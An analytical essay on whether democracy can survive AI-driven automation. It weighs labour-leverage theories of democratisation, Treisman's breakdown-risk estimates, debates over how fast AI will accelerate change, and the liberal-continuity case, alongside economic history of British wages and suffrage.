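If Boix is right, industrial societies aren't a single reference class. Britain in the 1840s was the most industrial country in the world, but it was less democratic than France, which gave all men the vote in 1848. An economy in which AI lowered the value of most people's work would resemble early industrial Britain more than postwar America in this respect, though it would be far richer. Boix adds that wealth makes it easier for governments to compensate the losers, so he doesn't think technology determines the outcome.

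Boix and Garfinkel also differ on how much automation would threaten democracy. Garfinkel's argument applies only if automation is nearly complete. Suppose people eat cheese only in sandwiches. Automating cheese production makes bakers more valuable, because cheaper cheese means more sandwiches. Workers lose their leverage only when machines bake the bread as well. Boix thinks politics can become unstable much earlier, when technology still requires many workers but makes their incomes very unequal.

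von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed theories of why democracies arose and why they lasted. He finds little support for the idea that rulers conceded because citizens had guns, since heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and it still took NATO air power to help bring down Gaddafi. He gives more weight to war between states, because most laws on universal suffrage in Europe came around major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers. He is cautious about education. Schooling could take decades to pay off, and each employer would get only a small part of the gain, so it is unclear why any particular factory owner would have supported it.

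Von Knebel concludes that the automation of labour and rising inequality are the biggest threats to democracy. His method makes such a conclusion likely, because he focused on causes that automation would probably affect. He largely left out democratic neighbours, small and homogeneous populations and earlier experience of political pluralism, partly because they are harder to change. He also focused on transitions that rulers started or assisted, which favours explanations based on rulers' interests. He shows several ways automation could weaken supports for democracy, but not how much democracy depends on those supports.

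Theories that rulers deliberately conceded democracy may also explain fewer transitions than they seem to. The historical evidence probably fits at least one of these theories in only 24 to 36 per cent of transitions, depending on how democratisation is measured. Many of the others may have happened because rulers miscalculated. If so, changing the incentives of later rulers would have less effect than these theories imply.

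### A model of the bargain

The labour argument can still be stated as a comparison of two costs. Suppose that a ruling group can either refuse democracy and repress the people who demand it, or concede and accept some redistribution. If the group cares only about its own wealth, it concedes when

$$F + pW + S > T - G$$

The left side is the cost of repression. $F$ is what the group spends on police and soldiers, $p$ is the chance that a revolt succeeds despite this spending, $W$ is the wealth the group would lose if it did, and $S$ is the income the group loses to strikes and disorder. The right side is the net cost of redistribution, where $T$ is what voters would tax away and $G$ is what the group gets back from public spending, for example through better-educated workers.

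| Term | Effect of industrialisation | Effect of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| $F$, cost of force | Rose, since conscripts might side with protesters | Falls if machines can police protests |
| $p$, chance of a successful revolt | Rose with cities and mass armies | Falls |
| $W$, wealth at risk | Rose | Rises further |
| $S$, strikes and disorder | Rose as supply chains grew longer | Falls, though people could still sabotage machines |
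| $T$, redistribution | Fell, since voters found capital harder to seize than land | Probably rises, since most people would have no wages |
| $G$, gains from public spending | Rose with the need for educated workers | Falls towards zero |

An example with invented numbers shows how automation could change the group's decision. Suppose the group's wealth in the industrial case is 100, with $F = 5$, $p = 0.1$, $S = 15$, $T = 30$ and $G = 10$. Repression costs 30 and redistribution costs 20, so the group concedes. Suppose automation then triples the group's wealth to 300, while $F$ falls to 2, $p$ to 0.01, $S$ to 1 and $G$ to 0. Repression now costs 6. If voters still want 30 per cent of the group's wealth, redistribution costs 90, so the group refuses.

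Garfinkel mentions a possible consolation, which is that very rich people might not mind sharing, because an extra million means little to someone with billions. The model partly supports him. Suppose that the group values its wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling matters equally, and that a revolt would take 99 per cent of it. Ignoring the other costs, the group prefers a 10 per cent tax to repression only if a revolt has more than about a 2.3 per cent chance of succeeding, because

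$$\frac{\ln(1/0.9)}{\ln(100)} \approx 0.023$$

For a 1 per cent tax the threshold is only about 0.2 per cent. With the example's 1 per cent chance of revolt, the group would refuse the first tax and accept the second. So abundance helps if people's demands shrink as a share of total wealth and rulers still have reason to fear revolt. When $p$ is practically zero, rulers need some other motive to be generous.

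The model treats the elite as one selfish actor, but real elites quarrel. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that people with new wealth supported democracy because they feared the existing rulers more than they feared poor voters. This could happen again if most business owners feared a few AI companies or a government that controlled them. The model also leaves out the possibility that people in power believe in democracy.

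It applies most directly to countries that aren't democratic yet. In an established democracy, the group would have to take power away from voters, at an additional cost $X$, so it attacks democracy only if $T - G$ exceeds $F + pW + S + X$. If $X$ is large, democracy can survive under conditions in which it would never have arisen.

### The record of rich democracies

In *Is democracy in danger?*, Daniel Treisman (2021) estimated how often established democracies fail. He used survival models, which relate the risk of a breakdown each year to features of the country, such as its income, growth and previous years of democracy. In his main model based on the Polity dataset, each doubling of income per head is associated with a risk about a third lower. Apart from cases of foreign occupation, he found that no democracy had ever failed at an income above about $26,000 per head or after lasting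 more than 52 years. The United States was far above both levels, with an income per head of $55,000 in 2018.

His estimates for the United States depend on how each dataset defines a breakdown. The risk in any single year is tiny, but Garfinkel's question covers a thousand years, so the table also shows what each yearly risk would imply if it stayed constant.

| Measure of breakdown | Estimated yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
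|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 0.0004 | 96% | 67% |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | 0.0007 | 93% | 50% |
| Freedom House, loss of "free" status | 0.006 | 55% | 0.2% |
| Lexical Index | 0.0000002 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Treisman warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. The last row shows why, since there is too little history to tell a risk of one in five million from one in fifty thousand. But the table also shows that he and Garfinkel needn't disagree, because a democracy can be very safe this year and still have about an even chance of ending within a millennium.

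Treisman's results count against some popular analogies. By the Polity estimates, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to lose its democracy as the United States was in 2018. In the model, the American economy would have to shrink by about 62 per cent in a year for American democracy to be as much at risk as Chile's was in 1972, the year before its military coup. The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), still estimates that the probability of an American breakdown is extremely low. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that democracies that backslid have survived more often than they have broken down, and that economic and institutional conditions protect the older democracies.

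Others think this confidence rests on too little history. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), also in the Journal of Democracy, argues that earlier theories of democratic stability would have drawn attention to the risk of backsliding, including in the United States. Treisman's data end between 2018 and 2020, so they don't show how American democracy has fared since.

A bigger problem with applying Treisman's models to automation is that income stands in for other things that protect democracy. He suggests that development helps because educated, skilled and connected people can watch their rulers and resist them. If AI made a country ten times richer but made its people's skills economically worthless, the models' estimate of the risk to democracy would fall because income had risen. Treisman says that his forecasts hold only if current mechanisms persist, and Garfinkel's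 argument concerns one that would not persist under automation.

### Whether political freedom was a fluke

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that industry led to democracy. He points out that through most of history, denser and more developed economies had less political freedom, and he draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney to explain why the last few centuries were different. Deudney argues that the United States was unusual in combining republican government with the size of an empire, which it did through a federal union. In the Second World War, the other democracies mostly fell to Germany, faced eventual conquest, or survived because of American help or distance. After the war, they depended on American power against the Soviet Union.

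Hanson imagines a world in which the Americas never existed. There would have been no large, empty-looking territory in which to try a new form of government, and traditional empires might have won the great wars. Industry could then have spread without democracy. If so, two centuries of industrial democracy are closer to one lucky case than to many independent successes, and are weak evidence about the next few centuries.

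The argument is plausible for the 1940s. Boix counts only 13 democracies in 1940, less than half the number after the First World War. But American power better explains why democracies survived attack than why they existed. It had little to do with France and Switzerland giving all men the vote in 1848. Democracy may also have contributed to American strength. Von Knebel reports that democracies have a good record in war, though this may be because they choose their wars more carefully.

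If Hanson is right that democracy spread mainly because the strongest country was democratic, AI would affect democracy's future less by changing whether citizens can strike than by changing which governments have the most capable military systems. Democracy could then decline even if the labour model is wrong about how it arose.

### Losing leverage while keeping the vote

Hadshar described how democracy might lose its force in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. She argues that, like rulers, anyone who wants to run Amazon or launch a coup now needs the cooperation of thousands of people who can refuse to help, but AI workers could replace them. Money would also turn into labour much faster, because copying an AI system takes only more computing power, whereas hiring and organising people is slow.

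In the model's terms, automation lowers $X$, the cost of taking power from voters, as well as the cost of repression. It therefore weakens the protection that Treisman found in old democracies. That protection may come partly from the number of officials, soldiers and judges who would have to cooperate to destroy such a democracy.

Qureshi objected that people who had fought for the vote would never let anyone take it away. Hadshar doesn't expect the United States to abolish voting either. But she imagines elections in which biased AI systems help parties select candidates who suit the technology companies, and the candidates compete by offering better handouts to people without jobs. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment, and most people might accept this because they were getting richer. Such a country might still pass Garfinkel's test for a proper democracy, so his forecast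 could fail even though his worry about power had come true.

Hadshar recognises that her scenario needs a lot to go wrong together. Almost everyone outside the small group would lose power, including many people who are now rich or influential, so they would have good reasons to stop it. She replies that they may not notice in time, may be busy with other crises, or may keep quiet in exchange for large returns on their investments.

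Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worse outcome as a tail risk. He thinks that capital and labour have depended on each other throughout history, and that capable AI and robots would end this. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He also doubts that everyone would be rich, because people who expect machines to outcompete them may stop learning skills, and output could shrink if AI and robots replaced humans.

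Carvalho uses the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies as a precedent, rather than earlier waves of automation. Colonialism is the closer comparison in one respect, because settlers often wanted the land more than the labour of the people living on it. But those settlers came from outside and mostly denied indigenous people a vote in the new governments. The citizens of a present-day democracy start with votes, courts and often family ties to the people who might stop needing them.

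Oil states are a less extreme but more common precedent. Hadshar compares a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which doesn't depend on taxing its citizens. Several Gulf monarchies have been rich for decades without becoming democratic, which fits the labour argument better than the idea that wealth is enough to produce democracy. The statistical evidence is mixed. Treisman found that oil and gas income was associated with more fragile democracies in the Freedom House data, but the results in his other datasets weren't statistically significant.

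Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that revenue that doesn't depend on citizens' work is more dangerous to countries without democratic institutions than to those that already have them. But Norway still needed people to staff its police, courts and army, and automation might replace them.

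## Whether centuries of institutional change could happen in years

Hadshar gives no evidence that the next shift in government will be much faster than past ones, but two other writers at Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argue that technology is about to speed up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they predict that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Much of their worry is that government wouldn't change as fast.

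### The twentieth century replayed in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925. An event from year $t$ then moves to

$$t' = 1925 + \frac{t-1925}{10}$$

If the century after 1925 were compressed into ten years, the 1969 moon landing would happen in the middle of 1929. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb early the next year. The Second World War would last about seven months. Thirty colonies would become independent states with written constitutions within a year, and the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all be founded in under eight months.

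If the Cuban missile crisis had been compressed from 13 days to 31 hours, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

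If every process had sped up equally, including human thought, history would have unfolded the same way, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its actual pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of their usual waking time. They expect something closer to this version, because machines would do research faster while people would still think, talk and learn at the old speed, and many institutions would keep their rigid schedules.

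The first version can mislead anyone who wants to know about government. It speeds up the histories of NATO and the transistor by the same factor of ten, so its institutions form quickly only by assumption. The real dates may be more informative. Those international bodies took about seven years to set up, after a world war had wrecked the previous order. Institutions can therefore be built quickly without AI, at least when the old ones have collapsed.

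### Why they expect a tenfold rate

The argument for the tenfold rate is based on growth in research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI "researchers" grow 25-fold a year. This growth has a limited effect now because AI contributes only a small part of the world's research. Once AI matches the human contribution, total research effort would grow at something like the AI rate.

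Doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year ($600^{1/10} \approx 1.9$). In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, or almost ten million-fold in ten years.

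This large margin for error protects against only some errors. The conclusion holds even if AI research grows much more slowly than expected. But more thinking, however much, may not help if the missing input is laboratory equipment or the months a drug trial needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for this. They also argue that AI would design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, which is plausible for computational biology but less so for particle physics.

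They add that a century of progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for no progress in medicine. A decade like that would meet their definition but might give courts and parliaments much less to deal with than the twentieth century did.

### What a term of office would cover

If change happens $r$ times faster than usual, a term of office lasting $T$ years covers $rT$ years' worth of change at the usual rate. With $r = 10$, a government elected for four years would govern through 40 years' worth of change. Fitting the seven centuries from 1325 to 2025 into one decade requires $r = 70$, and the same government would govern through 280 years' worth.

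| Period | Length | Change covered at 10 times the rate | At 70 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 1 year | 10 years | 70 years |
| Four-year term | 4 years | 40 years | 280 years |
| Schooling from age 5 to 18 | 13 years | 130 years | 910 years |
| A generation | 30 years | 300 years | 2,100 years |

At seventy times the usual rate, the 68 years for which the Nine ruled Siena would last less than twelve months.

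The seventyfold figure counts every year since 1325 as holding the same amount of change. For technology, this is almost certainly wrong. Suppose instead that each century brought twice as much technological change as the one before. Taking the last century as 1, all seven add up to

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 2$$

If the amount of technological change doubled each century, all the change since 1325 would equal about twice that of the twentieth century, and fitting it into a decade would require twenty times the twentieth-century rate. This doubling is hypothetical, but any similar assumption brings the medieval comparison much closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction of a century of technological change in a decade. The same reasoning doesn't extend to government, because nobody has shown that political change doubles every century. Their prediction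 therefore doesn't imply that government could change as much in a decade as it has since medieval times, which would be a larger amount of change and a different kind.

### Which parts of government could speed up

Almost every government process mixes work that AI might do faster with steps that take time for other reasons.

| Process | Work that AI might speed up | Steps that depend on something else |
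|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | Drafting, costing, comparing amendments | Hearings, bargaining, votes |
| Deciding a court case | Searching documents, drafting judgments | Notice periods, testimony, appeals |
| Collecting taxes | Checking returns, answering questions | The tax year, the right to object |
| Replacing a government | Polling, writing manifestos | The date of the election |
| Winning acceptance for a new authority | Explaining its decisions | A record that people can judge, and often a new generation |

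A formula from computing known as Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. If AI speeds up a share $s$ of the time a process takes by a factor of $k$, and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Suppose a law takes 24 months from proposal to enforcement, and drafting and analysis account for six of them. Even if AI did that work instantly, the law would still take 18 months, so the process would be only a third faster. AI would have to cut the time government processes take by at least 90 per cent to make them ten times as fast, and by about 98.6 per cent to make them seventy times as fast.

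Some steps in the right-hand column are easier to speed up than others. A legislature can shorten a notice period by passing another law and can sometimes call an election early. Trust is harder to build quickly, because people judge a court or a tax office partly by how it handled cases they know about, and those cases have to happen first. Attitudes that change mainly as younger people replace older ones take decades to shift unless people also start living differently.

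The formula also doesn't account for governments skipping steps, as when leaders issue an emergency decree without hearings or take power in a coup without an election. Communist parties across much of eastern Europe lost power between the summer of 1989 and early 1990, after four decades of rule. Building independent courts and honest tax offices in the same countries took much longer. Because a form of government can end in months but take much longer to replace, claims about timing should specify whether they refer to the end of the old system or the creation of a working new one.

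AI could make skipping steps easier. If a ruler let AI systems decide cases and settle disputes between ministries, human speed would no longer limit how fast those decisions were made. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help a good deal, but expect the speed of human brains to keep limiting good decisions. That limit applies only while people still make the decisions. The fastest way to reach a very different government is therefore probably also the one in which most people lose their say, as Hadshar fears.

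### The argument that diffusion takes decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to be large but to take decades. They argue that a technology must pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people and organisations adopt them, and their use then spreads through the economy as workplaces and rules change. Narayanan said in a conversation published by O'Reilly that this last stage takes longest, because whole industries and sometimes laws have to change.

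Their best-known historical evidence is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in 1881. According to Buteau's summary in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Factories took about forty years after the first stations opened to become half electric. Productivity growth then rose sharply in the 1920s.

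Early adopters of electric power gained little because they often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else the same. The larger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new jobs and managers who understood the point of the change.

A forty-year delay like electrification's would matter a great deal for government, because voters would have ten four-year terms in which to replace the people in charge. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate, the same amount of change would happen within a single term.

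Electrification is only one case, and David (1989) warned against taking the parallel between the dynamo and the computer too literally. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison but would give equal weight to others, including the productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive. Advanced AI may also differ from a dynamo, which couldn't redesign the factory and so remove the cause of the delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the argument that such systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems of their own deployment.

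This reply is strong where the delay comes from people not knowing how to use a technology, but weaker where it comes from law or conflicting interests. An AI system might learn a tax office's procedures in an afternoon, but it couldn't lawfully cancel a taxpayer's right to appeal. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it. Better technology has existed for decades, but no organisation is able to install it.

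### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor now think they were mostly wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI was arriving faster than earlier technologies as a cognitive bias. Someone who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers and faster connections, and learned about it in the meantime. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has sped up diffusion slightly but made it feel dramatically faster.

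The guide goes further in a footnote, which says that its whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly (recursive self-improvement). The main text says that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems. The two statements are compatible, but the footnote gives readers evidence to watch for.

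By 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, self-improvement had moved to the centre of their research plans. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they criticise the prediction of a compressed century for ignoring this. But they now call for "dramatic institutional change" and object to people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, they agree with sceptics that AI can't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years, but they think the next question should be how to make trials faster.

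This makes "decades" a less firm prediction, because it depends partly on how fast governments reform the rules that cause the delay. Both sides also assume that bureaucratic obstacles to using AI won't disappear by themselves. Otherwise, it would make little sense for MacAskill and Moorhouse to want governments to remove them before the technology accelerates.

### What recent figures show about the pace

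The capability figures favour MacAskill and Moorhouse. When they wrote in early 2025, the length of machine-learning task that the best models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. They extrapolated that within three to six years AI would be able to do many tasks that take experts up to a month. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, puts the doubling time for tasks at roughly four months. If the same number of doublings took four months each, three to six years would shrink to about two to three and a half. Anthropic also says its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Although the company is measuring its own product, the upward trend is hard to doubt.

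But writing code is only part of research. Kapoor and his colleagues report that when they gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That test covered only two case studies, and newer models may do better.

Software engineering also shows what can happen when AI takes over an occupation's most visible task. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI now does most of the writing of software, yet the number of employed engineers is still growing. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that a person will answer for, each about a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, doing the writing instantly would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

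His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start. That could well happen in business, where new firms can compete with old ones, but it is harder in government, where nobody can set up a new supreme court to compete with the existing one.

AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on whether the figures count people who have tried AI or measure how much they use it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a finding that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, double the 2023 share, and says that the internet took about five years to reach a level AI reached in two. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of one elite college, 80 per cent of students had adopted generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. It was free and ran on devices the students already owned, so they faced none of the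 building costs that slowed the adoption of electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a technology isn't the same as its diffusion. ChatGPT reached an often-cited 100 million users within two months of its launch, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day, though use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began selecting them automatically. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. These corrections are fair, but the figures are old by the standards of this technology. The rise after GPT-5 also suggests that changing a product can sometimes remove a barrier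 that looked like habit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives mixed evidence. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into clinics, which is still far less than electricity's forty years. But if technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a regulator who took three to five years to approve a system would do so after 30 to 50 years' worth of further progress.

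| Evidence | Side it favours | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task length doubling in about four months | Fast | Measures capability, not use |
| 40 per cent of US employees using AI at work | Fast | Counts any use, however slight |
| Software engineers still in demand | Slow | One occupation, a few years into the change |
| Three to five extra years for medical AI | Both | Average for a heavily regulated field |
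| No clear effect yet on the whole economy | Slow | Also expected early in a fast transition |

The last row comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which concludes that current figures "cut both ways". Productivity can stay flat while firms spend time and money reorganising, then rise sharply, so the lack of an effect today is consistent with either a slow transition or the start of a fast one.

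None of these figures covers courts, tax offices or parliaments. Clinics are probably the closest comparison, since they also work under detailed rules and answer for their mistakes. Narayanan says that policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media after it began to have massive effects. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a test that could be applied to government. If law, education and labour markets adapt within years, AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies. If AI overwhelms them within months, a break with that pattern becomes more likely. The test doesn't cover institutions falling steadily behind for ten years, which seems plausible given the medical figures.

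The slow spread of a technology doesn't rule out a sudden political break. Printing with a press began in Mainz nearly seventy years before Luther published his theses, and within thirteen years of the theses a number of German and Swiss cities had broken with Rome. Someone measuring the spread of printing in 1510 would have seen a gradual trend and no sign of when the break would come.

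## The argument that existing institutions will adapt

The most developed case for continuity is *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. It argues that liberalism, by which they mean markets under democratic government, offers the best institutions for the far future, even one with transformative AI and large colonies in space. They think writers who expect catastrophe have thought hard about technology but too little about how institutions would respond to it.

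Goldstein and Salib's main historical comparison is with Karl Marx. Like people who worry about AI today, Marx lived near the start of a radical economic change and noticed real dangers. Wages were under pressure, capital was accumulating, and power was collecting in a few hands. He extended these trends, predicted a crisis and wanted a transition to a society beyond capitalism. Goldstein and Salib point out that wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower and many more people share political power. Marx did not foresee how institutions and the economy would adapt. Property rights and freedom of contract helped industry grow, democratic governments built welfare states, and new occupations appeared that no Victorian could have foreseen, such as ultrasound technician. Rockefeller and Carnegie took enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel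 dominates world markets today.

This comparison is between forecasters as well as societies. It shows that a forecaster can be right about every trend and still be wrong about the outcome, because other people see the trends too and act on them. That is a fair warning to anyone who extrapolates from current trends, but it is weaker evidence that the next response will be as good or come soon enough.

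### Testing the standard arguments

Goldstein and Salib take the usual arguments for markets and democracy, identify the conditions each argument requires, and ask whether transformative AI, explosive industrial growth or the settlement of space would remove those conditions. Their case does not depend on Marx.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for markets on the grounds that prices bring together information scattered among millions of people. An AI planner could process far more data than a Soviet ministry, but it would still need something like a market to get that data. People can't put into words much of what they know about their work and their wants, and they reveal it only when they choose between real goods at real prices.

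They examine five arguments for democracy in the same way.

| Argument for democracy | How it works | Goldstein and Salib's view of the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Many voters pool what they know | Weaker, since technology improves everyone's predictions |
| Public goods | A leader who needs millions of supporters can't bribe them all | About the same |
| Commitment | The vote makes a promise of redistribution believable | Uncertain, perhaps stronger |
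| Error correction | Voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed | Stronger |
| Pluralism | Groups with different values can compromise | Stronger |

Most of these verdicts are reasonable, but they mainly concern whether democracy would still be worth having, rather than whether it would last. For example, being able to vote out a bad ruler becomes more valuable if a dictator could live for centuries, but that doesn't make a dictator more willing to allow elections.

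The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, in which a leader stays in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the group whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. Suppose a government has £100 billion to spend and could use it for a public service worth £5,000 to every resident. If the leader needs 25 million supporters, dividing the money among them would give each only £4,000, so the public service wins more support. If the leader needs only 500 supporters, each could receive £200 million, so giving them the money wins more support. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this logic would fail in the far future. It probably wouldn't, but it takes the size of the coalition as given. If automation let a leader rule with 500 supporters, selectorate theory would predict the neglect of public goods that pessimists fear.

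Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical updating, and deny that they are arguing for complacency. Their example is voting by AI systems. If each AI had a vote, its owner could gain more votes by copying it. In a country with 50 million human voters, if each AI voter cost £1,000 a year to run, a majority would cost about £50 billion a year. If running costs fell tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have for models of a given ability, a majority would cost £500 million a year two years later.

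They suggest that the law could deny the vote to AIs that merely carry out a person's wishes, limit how fast AIs reproduce, require random variation in the political views of new ones, or cap AIs' total share of the vote. Even if a cap held AIs to 10 per cent of the vote, a united bloc of them would decide any two-sided contest in which neither side had more than about 56 per cent of the human vote. Many of these rules would have to go into a constitution, presumably before the AIs and their owners had enough votes to block them.

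Goldstein and Salib reject the claim that markets and democracy will give way to something else, but they do not dispute claims that the change will be large. They imagine a federation of planets on which humans and many kinds of AI trade and vote. Its government could differ more from present-day Italy's than Italy's does from that of Siena under the Nine, and still count as liberal.

### What happened to British workers

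The problem with wages that Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels described was real. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. The rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10 per cent to over 20. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Engels published his book on the English working class in 1845, about when this period of slow wage growth was ending, and by the time Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, wages had been rising for a generation.

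Allen explains both phases with one model. New techniques raised demand for capital, including mills, tools and houses for people moving to the towns. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned high returns. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment came from landlords and from capitalists, who saved about a fifth of their profits. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise with output.

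The recovery happened because British employers couldn't easily replace workers with capital. A new mill needed more hands. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is zero when producers can't swap one input for the other at all and grows as swapping gets easier. Allen puts it at about 0.2 for 1810. In a textbook production function, simpler than the one Allen uses, the income of capital relative to that of labour is proportional to

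$$\left(\frac{K}{AL}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $K$ is capital and $AL$ is labour multiplied by its productivity. With $\sigma = 0.2$ the exponent is $-4$. If inventions raise $AL$ so that the ratio falls by 10 per cent, capital's income rises by about half relative to labour's, and later investment undoes the change. With $\sigma = 2$ the exponent is $+0.5$, and investment has the opposite effect, because every addition to the capital stock increases the owners' share. Wages might still grow, but more slowly than output. An AI system that can do most jobs is capital that replaces labour easily. So on Allen's account, the very process that ended Engels' pause could make a similar pause under AI longer.

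Other economic historians doubt that there was much of a pause. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects Allen's figure of 46 per cent to 39 per cent. Using newer estimates of national output, he finds that output per worker rose by only 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and real earnings by 12 per cent, so the puzzle is why both grew so slowly. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860, whereas Crafts estimates that it rose to 60 per cent.

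Much of that gap comes from prices. Cotton cloth and other manufactures, many of which Britain exported, were getting cheaper, so what workers made fell in price relative to what they bought. Wages adjusted for the prices of what workers produced, the right adjustment for calculating labour's share, grew faster than output per worker after 1800. The share of profits did rise, but at the expense of landlords. Crafts concludes that this period is not a good example of labour-saving technology badly reducing labour's share.

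*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes the stagnant wages to rapid population growth. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) argues that earlier estimates are too low for this period because they rely on daily wage rates, and nobody knows how many days people worked. It uses payments to workers on annual contracts instead. Its figures imply that real earnings rose by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840, nearly as much as output. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these figures.

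Both views weaken the analogy with Marx. If Allen is right, institutions survived a severe squeeze on workers, but it lasted decades and ended because employers needed more labour. If Crafts is right, the squeeze was mild, and surviving it is little evidence of how the same institutions would handle a severe one.

### How the vote widened

Goldstein and Salib describe the early industrial nations as liberal. Britain in 1830 had markets, courts and a parliament, but very few workers could vote.

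| Year | Who could vote after the reform | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | About one man in five in England and Wales | Riots in 1831, a revolution in France in 1830 |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns | Mass demonstrations, rivalry between the parties |
| 1884 | About 60 per cent of men | Peace at home |
| 1918 | Nearly all men over 21, and women over 30 who met a property test | The First World War |
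| 1928 | Women on the same terms as men | Peace |

Parliament was at first ungenerous to the industrial poor. Its Corn Laws kept imported grain expensive until 1846, which benefited landowners. Two years after the 1832 Reform Act, it passed a Poor Law that aimed to stop able-bodied people from getting relief outside the workhouse. State pensions and national insurance arrived between 1908 and 1911, about three quarters of a century after the Reform Act.

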